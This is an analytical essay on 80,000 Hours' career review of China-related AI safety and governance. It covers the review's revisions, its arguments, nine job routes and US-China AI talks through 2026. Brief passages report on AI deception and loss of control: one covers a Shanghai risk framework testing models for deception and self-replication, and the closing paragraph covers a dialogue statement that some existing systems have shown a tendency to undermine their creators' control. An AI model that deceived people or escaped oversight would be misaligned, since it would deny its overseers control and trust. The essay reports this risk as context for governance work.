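# The 80,000 Hours career review of China-related AI safety and governance

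## What is the review, and how has it changed?

80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance* is an online guide for people considering a career in reducing the risks of advanced AI, either inside China or between China and the West. The publisher, named after the rough number of hours in a working life, is a British nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want their work to do a lot of good. It has researched careers since 2011 and helped start effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to look for the most effective ways of doing good. It reached 50 staff around the start of 2026, according to its *Half-year update*.

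The guide is a "career review", the format 80,000 Hours uses to assess one line of work. It covers the arguments for and against the work, the jobs, who would do well in them and what to do next. According to the EA Forum's *80,000 Hours* entry, the organisation bases its recommendations on two frameworks. One ranks the world's problems by importance, tractability (how much progress extra effort would probably bring) and neglectedness (how few people or resources a problem gets for its size). The other ranks careers by the impact of the role, supportive working conditions and career capital, meaning the skills, credentials, contacts and reputation that help a person in later jobs. Both frameworks include personal fit, which is how well a person would do in a job compared with others who might take it.

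AI safety is technical work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, for example by acting against human intentions. AI governance is work on the laws, standards, company policies and international agreements that shape how people build and use AI. China–Western coordination is work to build understanding, shared standards or agreements on AI risk between Chinese and Western actors. Some of it happens through Track II dialogue, which is unofficial talks between experts or former officials, held alongside or in place of talks between governments.

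### The 2018 guide

The review grew out of a broader 80,000 Hours document, *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, published in February 2018 (below, "the 2018 guide"). Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, wrote it with Brian Tse, according to the podcast page of the organisation's *80k After Hours*. They opened with the Chinese government's plan, from summer 2017, to lead the world in AI and build a $150 billion industry by 2030, but AI was only part of their subject. They argued that China mattered to nearly every problem on 80,000 Hours' list, including engineered pandemics, nuclear security and factory farming, and that few people in the West knew much about the country. American colleges had three times as many students studying French as Chinese.

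Todd and Tse therefore made "China specialist" one of the organisation's priority paths. They roughly guessed that the effective altruism community needed at least 10 people who had spent three years or more living in China or studying these topics. As an illustration, they assigned four of them to AI, two to biological risk and two to foreign relations. The path was for people interested in China and inclined towards humanities research. They thought readers with strong quantitative skills would probably do better to go straight into AI or biorisk research.

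A good part of the guide explains why Todd and Tse did not want readers to promote effective altruism in China. They preferred a small number of strong connections with Chinese experts. First impressions are hard to undo, as 80,000 Hours had learned at home, where many people still thought it mainly told graduates to earn money and donate it. In China a mistake could do more damage, because the government is wary of non-governmental groups that seek grassroots change, and a blacklisting would be almost irreversible. The first Chinese translation of "effective altruism" had also implied heavy self-sacrifice and sounded like a foreign political ideology, and one possible translation of "existential risk" was very close to the name of a computer game.

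80,000 Hours has edited the guide unevenly since 2018. The current copy uses Coefficient Giving, the name Open Philanthropy took in late 2025, but still includes the statement that no Chinese organisation works explicitly on long-term AI safety. The link immediately after that statement leads to a review that now names several such organisations.

### A page for AI alone

Four years later, 80,000 Hours published a separate review of the AI part. It came out on 9 February 2022, the date on the listing for a 48-minute narration, 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance paths* (2022). Until then the organisation had only the general path, "China specialists", which was eighth of the ten priority paths it had announced on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site.

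Todd explained the change in a Twitter thread, 80,000 Hours' *Which career paths are highest-impact?*, which upcarta's *Benjamin Todd* page dates to 25 March 2022. His method was to list the most pressing problems, identify what is holding up progress on each, look for careers that would help and that at least 30 people could take up, and rank those careers by impact, assuming a person fits all of them equally well. The new China path entered the top ten, and the broader one moved down to "sometimes recommended". Todd conceded that there was little AI safety research in China at the time, but he saw a good chance that the most powerful AI systems would come from there at some point in the next 50 years. On that reasoning, the path was a bet on building up a field early. He called the whole ranking "sketchy" and said that a person's fit usually matters more.

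80,000 Hours then came to expect advanced AI much sooner. In April 2025, it announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do almost all cognitive work at least as well as people. It argued that AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade and that there was limited time to influence it before laws and norms settled. In the forum version of the announcement, 80,000 Hours (2025) added that older material would stay online.

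80,000 Hours updated the China review ten months later. Nothing in the revised text connects the two events, and the new urgency is hard to find in it. The page has no estimate of when AGI might arrive, and its advice to would-be safety researchers still begins with graduate school and ends with seniority "in the long run".

### What the 2026 revision changed

The date of the update is slightly uncertain. *All our research*, 80,000 Hours' running list of publications, puts it under February 2026 and shows no later update to the review by August. The revised text is undated, but it mentions a Chinese visa that began in October 2025 and includes a list of think tanks current "as of 2026", which is consistent with the February date. However, a copy saved in April 2026 still has the previous version, 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance paths* ("the earlier text"), so people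 who found the review that spring could have read either version. The saved copy also isn't exactly what readers saw in 2022, since it links to a podcast episode from 2024.

The two versions share most of their wording and list the same nine kinds of job in the same order. The revised title drops the word "paths". In the earlier text, 80,000 Hours grouped the jobs under three headings: those most suitable for people of Chinese citizenship or heritage, those where citizenship mattered less, and those where its relevance was unclear. The narration's chapter list has the same headings, so the grouping dates from 2022. The revised text puts the jobs in a single list, after a new section on whether a person needs to be Chinese, which treats citizenship as one consideration among several. 80,000 Hours had originally placed research jobs at Chinese companies under the first heading and said in a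 footnote that a Chinese work visa generally requires two years of relevant experience. The revised text replaces that footnote with a mention of the October 2025 visa for foreign scientists and engineers.

The review's list of Chinese companies grew from four to nine. The earlier text named Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and RealAI, a startup with links to Tsinghua University. 80,000 Hours kept all four and added DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), SenseTime and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). The additions were overdue, although DeepSeek and Moonshot could not have been in the original because neither existed in February 2022.

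80,000 Hours also replaced almost all of its evidence that people in China care about AI safety. The earlier evidence was fairly thin. The Beijing Academy of AI, a state-backed research institute, had advertised for researchers with safety-relevant skills, and Chinese bodies had issued principles that resembled a well-known Western set. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, had surveyed 49 Chinese AI researchers in early 2020. Of these, 71% thought the general level of concern about AI safety in China was moderate and 6% thought it was significant, while 96% agreed that international conventions and safeguards were needed.

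The revised text replaces them with actions by institutions. Chinese laboratories publish safety research on frontier systems. Rules for generative AI that came into force in 2023 require security assessments. A 2025 national governance framework acknowledges the danger of losing human control over AI. Leading Chinese scientists signed a statement at an international dialogue in Shanghai the same year.

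The regulations and statements are better evidence than a six-year-old survey of 49 people, but they are evidence of something different. They show that officials and senior scientists take up the subject in public, but not how widely working researchers share the concern, which the survey had at least tried to measure. 80,000 Hours still infers that the problem is "somewhat tractable", and still describes itself as highly uncertain how much extra effort can improve coordination. The revised text replaces "the above survey suggests" with "these developments suggests", leaving the verb uncorrected.

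The warnings about working at Chinese AI companies are the most substantial addition. In the earlier text, 80,000 Hours presented a safety job at such a company mainly as a chance to encourage safer development from within. It now says the company's leadership should already care about the risks, because attitudes are hard to change from inside. It adds that these jobs carry "a substantial risk of harm", since a new employee might simply speed up the technology and worsen the race. It also cautions that some policy roles could look good for the world but mostly serve the company's success. Much of this thinking was not available in 2022. 80,000 Hours first published its general review on whether to work at a frontier AI company in June 2023, according to its author archive, and the revised text refers readers to that review.

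Another new warning from 80,000 Hours is that working at Z.ai, Huawei or SenseTime might later make it harder to get a US security clearance, the government permission to handle secret information that some policy jobs require. All three companies are on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which it restricts exports. The Beijing Academy of AI is also on the list.

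### What it left alone

The revision is thorough about China but much less thorough about everything else. The estimate of how many people work on China–Western coordination in AI is still "around 100" "as of 2021", based on a count from October of that year. The figures for the Chinese and American shares of world GDP come from World Bank data described in a footnote as the "most recent (2019)". The options for further exploration include a United Nations panel on digital cooperation that delivered its final report in 2019, so this item was already out of date when the review first appeared.

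The passage on Western AI companies is the most out of date. 80,000 Hours names OpenAI, DeepMind, Facebook AI Research and Google Brain as examples of leading labs "currently" based in the US and the UK. Google merged Google Brain into DeepMind in April 2023, and Anthropic, which belongs on any such list in 2026, is missing. The outdated examples matter because the passage supports a recommendation of policy work at these labs as high-leverage, on the grounds that Chinese developers watch them closely. Whoever revised the page seems not to have reconsidered that recommendation.

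The four arguments against the career are also almost word for word the same as before. The political obstacles they describe date mostly from 2020 and 2021, and include British vetting rules for foreign postgraduates and Chinese sanctions on European researchers. The new section on citizenship includes more recent evidence, but only in a footnote, which cites a law firm's report that investigations of researchers with ties to China rose sharply in early 2025.

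### How to read the rating

Both versions have the same two labels near the top. One is "Based on a shallow investigation", which 80,000 Hours kept even though the revision replaced much of the evidence. The other is "Sometimes recommended — personal fit dependent", which 80,000 Hours explains as meaning that the career will be the highest-impact option for some people if their fit is especially good.

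That second label is confusing because Todd's 2022 thread put the AI path in the top ten and moved the broader China path down to "sometimes recommended". The labels are now reversed, with no explanation on either page. The AI review is "Sometimes recommended", while the 2018 guide is "Recommended". The guide is also described as a "medium-depth investigation", although Todd and Tse called the research behind their career options several weeks of "very preliminary" work. In August 2025 the website listed the AI path under 80,000 Hours' *Top-recommended careers*, which contradicts the review's label. The most likely explanation is that different people set the labels and lists at different times, so the labels are not good evidence that 80,000 Hours now prefers general China expertise to work on AI.

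The lists are probably the better guide to what the organisation thinks. As of June 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Top career paths* has 24 entries, including China-related AI safety and governance. Six are marked "Key bottleneck", 80,000 Hours' term for whatever most holds up progress on a problem. These are AI safety fieldbuilding, grantmaking, pandemic prevention, US electoral politics, scaling organisations and technical governance. The China path does not have the mark, but neither does technical AI safety research, which Todd had placed first in 2022, so its absence hardly amounts to a low opinion of the work. 80,000 Hours counts the China path among the best it knows for a person who suits it, but does not list it among those where the shortage of people is most acute.

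## Why does it say more people are needed, and is that right?

80,000 Hours gives five reasons for taking up this work. Two are about the size of the problem, and the other three are about whether effort would help, how few people are working on it, and what someone would still gain if their plan failed.

The first reason is economic. A country that makes AI safer lowers the risk of catastrophe for everyone, but it alone bears the drawbacks, such as slower AI progress at home. Economists call such a benefit a global public good, and markets tend to supply too little of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five equal countries could each take a precaution that costs $30 million and brings the world a benefit worth $100 million, or $20 million per country. No country gains by acting alone, since it would pay $30 million to receive $20 million. If all five act, each pays $30 million and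 receives $100 million. 80,000 Hours cites the protection of the ozone layer as proof that countries can provide such goods together. It expects AI to be harder, because governments and companies want the advantages of being first and may neglect safety to get them.

Two of the review's footnotes soften the argument. A company that enters a market second can free-ride on the leader's research, so being first may matter less than people assume. Races to be first also don't always ruin safety, because market forces, regulation and legal liability encourage caution. Developers also have their own reasons not to lose control of a system, so the public-goods problem is probably worst for the most expensive precautions, such as slowing down. The argument fits that case well. *Bessent*, an Associated Press story by Sedensky (2026), reports that President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development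 on the grounds that it would help China catch up.

The second reason is that relations between the US and China are too strained for coordination to happen by itself. According to power transition theory, conflict becomes more likely when a challenger approaches the strength of the dominant country, especially if the challenger dislikes the existing order. Leaders in the two countries also disagree about governance, values and the legitimate uses of technology. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that scholars dispute both the theory and the importance of ideology. It doesn't address the more awkward problem that bad relations make coordination more necessary but also make it harder for one more specialist to achieve anything.

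A lot therefore depends on the third reason, growing interest in AI safety within China. The fourth is that very few people work on China–Western coordination. The fifth is that people whose AI plans fail can use their China expertise elsewhere, because China matters to almost every problem on the organisation's list and Western demand for people who understand the country is growing.

### How few people?

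80,000 Hours guesses that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide work full-time on AI governance, and that fewer than 10% of them are actively trying to improve China–Western coordination. That makes fewer than 100 people, but the review's next paragraph gives the figure as "only around 100 people", as of 2021.

"Around 100" is an estimate that allows for more than 100 people, which "fewer than 100" rules out. The only data given for the 10% come from October 2021, when 80,000 Hours counted staff at two organisations: the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research group, and the Partnership on AI, an American coalition of companies and nonprofits. Three of their 60 staff, or 5%, worked on China-related topics, which would give 50 people even if the whole field had 1,000. The sample is also so small that, if it were random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about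 1% to 14%, or 10 to 140 people.

The sample wasn't random, and its flaws could make the estimate too high or too low. The 60 included affiliates and research fellows, who may not have been full-time, and "China-related topics" could cover ordinary analysis of Chinese policy unrelated to coordination. Both would inflate the estimate. But the two organisations are Western, so the sample doesn't cover people who do this work from Beijing or Shanghai, which could make the estimate much too low.

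The field has also grown. By a rough tally in September 2025, organisations focused on AI safety had about 1,100 full-time staff, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical work and 500 worked on governance, policy and advocacy. About 43 of the 500, or roughly 9%, were at five organisations that are Chinese or work mainly between China and the West. That share is close to the upper limit 80,000 Hours had guessed. However, not all 43 work on coordination, and the tally missed some Chinese groups, as well as China specialists inside larger Western institutions. Nobody appears to have counted properly, but a total between 100 and a few hundred seems likely for late 2026.

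A few hundred people is still very few for a problem of this size, so the field is still neglected. But the larger number weakens 80,000 Hours' argument that, because so few people work in the field, each additional person should have a high impact, other things being equal. On a common assumption about diminishing returns, the value of one more person is inversely proportional to the number already there, so a newcomer adds a third as much if the field has 300 people instead of 100.

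### How many people know China?

A shortage of people working on AI coordination is different from a shortage of people who know China well. The evidence that too few people know China well is better in some ways but less relevant in others.

The 2018 guide had little evidence that more people were needed beyond a comparison between students of French and students of Chinese. 80,000 Hours added that interest in Japanese was about as high as interest in Chinese, although China has ten times Japan's population, and Todd mentioned that he studied history at school for 13 years without a single module on China. Todd and Tse chose the target of at least 10 specialists so that several people could cover each major area. They did not base it on any measure of demand. They thought reaching it would require 30 or more people to try the path seriously, and a network of over 100 within two years.

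Fewer than 2,000 Americans a year study in China, down from about 11,000 in 2019, according to *America's China Talent Challenge* (2026). Most of the remaining students are undergraduates on short programmes. A group of eight academics, former officials and exchange specialists wrote the report for the US-China Education Trust, a nonprofit in Washington. The group expects a critical shortage of people with deep experience of China within a decade, as today's specialists retire.

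The group consulted more than 50 organisations and individuals between September 2025 and January 2026, and most of its members travelled to Beijing in December. Its enrolment data come from Open Doors, a survey by the Institute of International Education that counts students studying for credit. The group predicted the shortage using its own judgement, not a model. The US Embassy in Beijing paid for the project, and many of the people consulted run exchange programmes, so they had an interest in the conclusion. But the fall in enrolment of more than 80% is hard to attribute to bias.

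The figure is only indirect evidence that AI work needs more people. USCET restricted its study to the social sciences and humanities, and a count of students is a poor measure of how many experts already exist. The figure also leaves out Americans who learn Chinese in Taiwan, Europeans and, more importantly, Chinese people who have studied or worked in the West, who may be the best qualified to work between the two sides. There could be enough bilingual AI researchers even if there is a severe shortage of American China scholars.

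The figure is better support for the fifth reason than for the fourth. USCET found that US agencies have trouble recruiting people who know China, which makes the expertise a good fallback. It has also become harder to acquire. The US government closed or suspended several programmes that paid for study in mainland China, including Fulbright fellowships and the Boren Awards. 80,000 Hours still cites the Boren Awards as a sign that the government wants people to study in China.

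### Would more effort help?

80,000 Hours bases its view that the problem is "somewhat tractable" largely on official and semi-official activity in China. The government issued rules for generative AI in 2023, and a 2025 governance framework also covers the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Leading institutions have formed a national association for AI safety and development, and Premier Li Qiang has proposed an international body to coordinate regulation. But 80,000 Hours is comparing this with a hypothetical China in which nobody cares about AI safety, which is an easy standard to meet.

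Some of this evidence is out of date. Li's proposed body now exists as the World AI Cooperation Organization. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) describe its launch in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, which they wrote for the Asia Society, an American nonprofit, after three of them attended China's main AI conference in Shanghai in July. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement, none of them a major Western democracy, and the organisation concentrates on AI training and infrastructure for developing countries. So far it is not a place where China and the West could coordinate on advanced AI. The 2023 rules are also weak evidence. As Kristy Loke explains in the same collection, they focus on prohibited, harmful or politically sensitive content, and a government could want to regulate such content without worrying about losing control of AI.

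Lao Mein (2023), a blogger in China, made an older version of this objection in *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, arguing that Western readers were mistaking domestic regulation for interest in a treaty. A country can regulate its nuclear power stations without wanting to give up nuclear weapons. The blogger saw almost no safety field in China after more than five years of attempts to build one, and blamed a lack of people who could work in both the Western effective altruism world and the Chinese technical one. Oddly, that diagnosis is close to the case 80,000 Hours makes for the career. Among readers who disagreed with the post, one complained that it had almost no evidence, and another replied that senior Chinese leaders, many of them engineers, were easier to engage on technical risk than Western politicians.

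Much has changed since then, but observers at the same conference in 2026 still came away with different impressions. Paul Triolo saw a safety community that had matured quickly. Writing with Graylin and colleagues, he says China has no single AI safety institute because it is building a network instead, in which the Shanghai AI Laboratory develops tests for frontier models and institutes in Beijing work out which risks to test for. He concedes there is little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to a company's model before release.

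Alvin Wang Graylin was more sceptical. People close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. Companies generally treated safety as a compliance matter, and loss of control was largely absent from their priorities, although some safety institutions were paying it more attention. He concluded that proposals about AI escaping human control are unlikely to get far in China, but that proposals to stop criminals and terrorists from using AI in cyber, biological or chemical attacks might. He also found that his contacts were willing to cooperate but doubted that the US would keep its side of an agreement.

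These two accounts are more compatible than they look, because Triolo mostly describes research institutes and Graylin mostly describes regulators and companies. People at the institutes seem to be genuinely interested in the risks that most concern 80,000 Hours. The companies that build the most capable systems, and the regulators that oversee them, seem to have little interest in those risks.

The two governments have meanwhile gone further than the revised text suggests. In May 2026 they agreed to start new talks on AI safety, which former US officials argued would serve American interests by showing Washington China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). The first session took place in September as part of the trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month the two countries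 agreed to hold another round in November and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but "super intelligence" is just Trump's preferred name for AI (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

The US and China had agreed to have a channel, but in mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination on safety and Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI. They also agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo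 Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). That would be a significant step, but BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, so the evidence is weak. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought new American restrictions on AI chips were already straining the truce.

All this makes the problem look more tractable, at least for some kinds of work, than it did in February, when 80,000 Hours revised the page. People who understand both the technology and the other country are needed to define an AI incident, decide how serious it must be before one government warns the other, and design tests that both sides accept. Graylin reports Chinese support for an international standard for safety evaluation, and mentions the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement as a model because the US and the Soviet Union signed it while expecting to remain adversaries.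 The public-goods argument is strongest for an agreement to slow down or limit the most advanced systems, but there is much less sign that specialists could bring one about.

### Why recommend a path that will probably achieve little?

80,000 Hours is frank that most people who take its advice here should expect to make little difference. It lists four conditions for a large impact:

- The person is in a position to influence key decisions when they have to be made.
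- The person has the judgement and expertise to push those decisions in a good direction.
- AI turns out to have major downsides or upsides.
- The coordination problems can be solved, but would not be solved anyway.

The second condition is harder to meet than it sounds. In a footnote, 80,000 Hours draws a comparison with the Industrial Revolution, whose long-run effects a smart and motivated person at the time would probably have struggled to make better or worse. The fourth condition has two parts. An agreement must be possible, which it isn't if the advantages of leading in AI are too great, and governments must need help to reach it, or the extra specialist is unnecessary.

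80,000 Hours considers it "somewhat unlikely" that all four will hold and gives no probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 40% chance and that they are independent. The chance of all four holding is then 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%. Out of 1,000 people on the path, about 26 would have a large impact, so the median person would achieve little. The average could still be high. If the alternative is a job certain to do one unit of good, the China path has the higher expected impact as long as success is worth more than about 39 units.

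The result is very sensitive to the assumptions. If each condition had a 74% chance, the chance of all four would be about 30%, which is closer to what most people would call "somewhat unlikely", and success would need to be worth only a little over three units. The conditions are also probably not independent. People with good judgement are more likely to get the right job. If the first two conditions always occurred together, the 2.6% would rise to 6.4%. The last two may work against each other, because the more powerful AI becomes, the more a country has to lose by holding back.

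The last two conditions are also the same for everyone. If no agreement between the US and China is possible, all 1,000 people fail, however good they are. An individual can improve the odds of the first two conditions but not the last two, so the backup options are an important part of the recommendation. The calculation also counts failure as zero, although 80,000 Hours warns that people in this field can do harm.

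## Which jobs does it recommend?

80,000 Hours recommends nine kinds of job and does not rank them, because it thinks the right choice depends mostly on the person. Two are in technical research in China and two in Chinese policy work. Three are for people who want to work across borders, and the last two are with Western companies and think tanks.

### Technical research in China

A safety researcher can work at a Chinese AI company or at an academic lab. The research is much the same in both and covers alignment (making a system pursue the goals its developers intend), robustness (making it behave properly when given strange or hostile inputs) and interpretability (working out what happens inside it). Company researchers can apply their results directly to widely used products. 80,000 Hours also hopes they will interest other researchers in safety by publishing and speaking at conferences,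 and that senior researchers will help shape industry standards, for example by commenting on draft policies.

80,000 Hours suggests that candidates first study at a top graduate school, publish in leading venues and work at a major AI safety or technology company, in any country. It admits that a researcher can do little at a company whose leaders don't already care about the risks, and that outsiders can't easily tell which leaders do. It advises readers to talk to employees before joining. Most of the nine companies it names have done some relevant work, such as testing whether hostile inputs can make a model misbehave.

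Public commitments are not much help in judging individual companies. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, describes voluntary promises that 17 Chinese companies made in December 2024, including one about safety teams. Five more companies had signed by July 2025, but these mainly made phones, security software and telecoms equipment. The companies' published examples of their practices were too generic for Concordia AI to learn much about any one company.

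Academic labs have more published research to show. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of 80,000 Hours' suggestions, published a risk framework in 2025 and tested 18 leading models against it. The framework sets warning levels and red lines for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception by the model and self-replication. Concordia AI co-wrote the framework, so it isn't a neutral judge of the framework's quality, but the research is at least public and specific.

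University researchers can also teach, supervise students and work with industry. A Peking University group, for example, has worked with Alibaba on alignment. Many departments have close links to government, so senior academics may be able to contribute to policy. Junior researchers have less freedom, so 80,000 Hours advises them to choose a lab that already works on safety. More senior researchers could join any well-resourced lab and start a safety project there. For someone who mainly wants to do safety research, a university seems a better choice than a company, especially because Graylin found that Chinese companies generally treat safety as a compliance matter.

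### Policy work in China

Governance researchers at Chinese think tanks and universities write recommendations for the government or do research that is more public. 80,000 Hours thinks this could be especially valuable because most of these institutions have government ties, so they can reach policymakers more directly than many British or American think tanks. One example is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which answers to the industry ministry. According to Concordia AI, the academy has an important role in safety evaluation, policy advice and standards, and its head warned publicly in 2025 that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

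The best candidates have degrees from top Chinese universities such as Peking, Tsinghua or Renmin. 80,000 Hours reports that employers typically prefer a first degree in computer science, AI or electronic engineering over one in the humanities, and that a postgraduate degree in public policy is an ideal next step. That preference can't be universal, because Qingfeng Yang, who supervises doctoral students in philosophy at Fudan University, led a team of 12 researchers on a report that Fudan's AI governance centre co-released. The report's advisers came from law, philosophy, standardisation and journalism.

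80,000 Hours says that some institutions have much more influence than others, and it singles out Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy as particularly influential. The center's members are mostly retired officials, however, so a new graduate couldn't expect the same access. Citizenship also matters more on this route than on most others.

Policy jobs inside Chinese AI companies involve assessing the risks of new systems, designing rules for who is accountable for them, and working with government departments or industry bodies on standards. If one company adopts good practices, others may copy them. 80,000 Hours suggests looking at Tencent and Alibaba's research institutes, and at compliance jobs, which DeepSeek has advertised under the title "AGI Legal Counsel". Compliance jobs require legal expertise and some technical knowledge. At a company with no research institute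 or compliance jobs, a person could try to raise safety issues from the government relations, legal or strategy team, or from the chief executive's office.

The difficulty is getting colleagues to act on safety when doing so might reduce profits. 80,000 Hours also warns that outsiders can rarely tell which teams have real backing from the leadership, and that a company may not take safety seriously until something goes wrong in public. A person might therefore spend years building a network before having any influence. Compliance work is probably the easiest of these jobs to find, since Chinese law requires companies to do it. But much of it concerns prohibited content, so it may have little to do with catastrophic risk.

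### Work across borders

**Long-term research groups** study large risks over longer periods than ordinary think tanks do. A researcher might analyse the political and economic forces that will affect how China uses advanced AI, or recommend ways to reduce racing between Chinese and foreign companies. 80,000 Hours likes this route because think tanks focused on national security may feel pressure to help their own country stay ahead. It names four groups, including GovAI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, but is unsure how much room any of them has for full-time China staff. As a fallback, it suggests volunteering or contract work, which would suit an established academic much better than someone who needs a first job, because it requires proposing and running a project with little direction.

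**Research on cooperation.** "Cooperative AI" is the study of how AI systems, and the people who use them, can reach outcomes that are good for everyone involved even when their interests differ. Suppose two companies' AI agents are negotiating a contract. Each could bluff and lose a deal that would have benefited both, and a researcher might look for rules or a mediator that would make honesty the better strategy. The field draws on game theory, machine learning and the study of systems with many agents. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has argued that a machine's methods for inferring what a person wants must also work when the two share an environment and interact.

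80,000 Hours thinks such research could inform proposals for coordination between countries. It lists four Chinese labs that seem to do relevant work, but it hasn't looked at them in depth and gives no entry requirements. This is the most speculative of the nine routes. Governments often fail to cooperate because they distrust each other or want different things, and better negotiating software would not obviously change either.

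**Translation and publishing.** Translators make Chinese writing on AI available in English, and publishing advisers help bring English books on AI safety to Chinese readers, as they did with Russell's *Human Compatible*. The idea is that two countries need a shared understanding of the risks before they can agree on what to do about them. Experience translating technical material helps, as do contacts. 80,000 Hours says full-time jobs specialising in AI safety are hard to find and suggests contract work.

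Jeffrey Ding is the best-known example of where translation can lead. His Chinese helped him get an internship at the Oxford research programme that later became GovAI. In 2018 he started ChinAI, a newsletter that translates and comments on Chinese writing about AI, after noticing that Western news about AI quickly appeared in Chinese while little went the other way. Translation gave him an unusual body of evidence and an audience. He built a research career on them and later became a professor of political science in Washington. He also started when very few people in the West were reading this material, an advantage nobody starting in 2026 would have.

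### Has machine translation replaced the translator?

The revised text does not discuss machine translation, which is a strange omission from a page about AI. A reader who knows no Chinese can now put a policy document into a chatbot and get a good English version in seconds. Chinese institutions also publish more in English. The organisers of the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai released their action plan for global AI governance in both languages, and Concordia AI summarises Chinese developments for English readers. The imbalance that Ding noticed came partly from the cost and delay of translation, which have both almost disappeared.

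Readers still have to interpret the translated text. In DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi Jinping's speech at the 2026 conference, specialists read his distinction between "inherent and secondary risks" as a possible sign that he worries about flaws in the design of AI models, and not just about how people use them. They also compared the speech with an essay published the day before in the Communist Party's main theory journal, which used a broader idea of human control. Software can translate the phrase accurately, but a reader would still need to know that the wording was significant and which other text to compare it with. The Chinese word *anquan* is also hard to interpret because it means both "safety" and "security".

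Some important material is also never published. Premier Li Qiang's full speech at the 2025 conference went further than the official summary, which Concordia AI could report because its staff attended. Demand for plain translation has probably fallen a lot, but people who can choose, check and explain Chinese sources are still useful. Those skills are closer to an analyst's than a translator's, so translation now makes more sense as a way into research than as a career.

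### Western companies and think tanks

Policy advisers at American and British AI companies do similar work to their Chinese counterparts, but focus more on communicating with China. They could set up joint safety research with Chinese academics, or advise colleagues on how an announcement will come across in Beijing. 80,000 Hours considers this work high-leverage because Chinese developers respect the leading Western companies and watch what they do.

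The review also says that these companies rarely advertise such jobs and that it is unclear how many exist. Someone with a background in China might have to take a general policy job and add the China work themselves. Companies may also avoid contact with China for fear of a political or media backlash. That fear seems reasonable in late 2026. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has called Chinese models "dangerous" and argued that the American lead is the best defence against them, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

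China analysts at Western think tanks study Chinese AI and advise policymakers through reports and briefings. Journalists often quote them, so they can also influence public debate. 80,000 Hours recommends Mandarin and a degree in international relations, China studies or security studies. Some jobs require a security clearance. 80,000 Hours expects only a small fraction of jobs to require one at the think tanks it names, which include the Carnegie Endowment, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Brookings.

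The Carnegie Endowment's (2025) analysis of China's national AI safety association is a good example of the work. Its analysts concluded that the government probably supported the association mainly to gain a role in global discussions, and that the government's immediate priority was economic growth. These conclusions would be useful to an American official deciding whether to work with the association.

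The number of jobs is the hardest thing to find out about each of the nine routes. 80,000 Hours gives no count of vacancies and mentions only a few past advertisements. Many of the employers it names are active. Carnegie and two Tsinghua institutes helped to run a workshop on AI crises in 2025. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) is a briefing for participants in an international dialogue that July. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, of Tsinghua's security centre, called on Chinese, American and other scientists to work out how outsiders could check a model without seeing its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. But an institute can publish a lot without hiring anyone, so it makes sense to check current vacancies before spending years preparing to work for one of them.

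### How does a Track II dialogue work?

80,000 Hours mentions Track II dialogue in one sentence, as something think tank researchers may lead or attend, but does not include it among the nine routes. The participants typically talk in private for a few days and then publish recommendations. For example, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025), Americans and Chinese met off the record in Beijing in October 2025 for the eighth meeting in a series, where they discussed semiconductors, AI and mobile networks. Participants can explore ideas that a serving official could not raise without seeming to commit the government.

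The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the best-known series about extreme risks. The computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, and Russell started it in 2023, and the nonprofit Safe AI Forum organises the meetings. The fourth took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. Concordia AI reports that the signatories of its statement included Bengio, Yao, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and a co-founder of the Chinese AI company StepFun.

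The signatories warned that future systems might deceive people and escape their control. They asked developers for assurances that their most advanced systems are safe, and called for investment in AI that is safe by design. They also wanted countries to commit to verifiable "red lines", meaning things an AI system must never do. Participants at earlier meetings had mostly described such dangers as future ones, but in Shanghai they agreed that some existing systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control.

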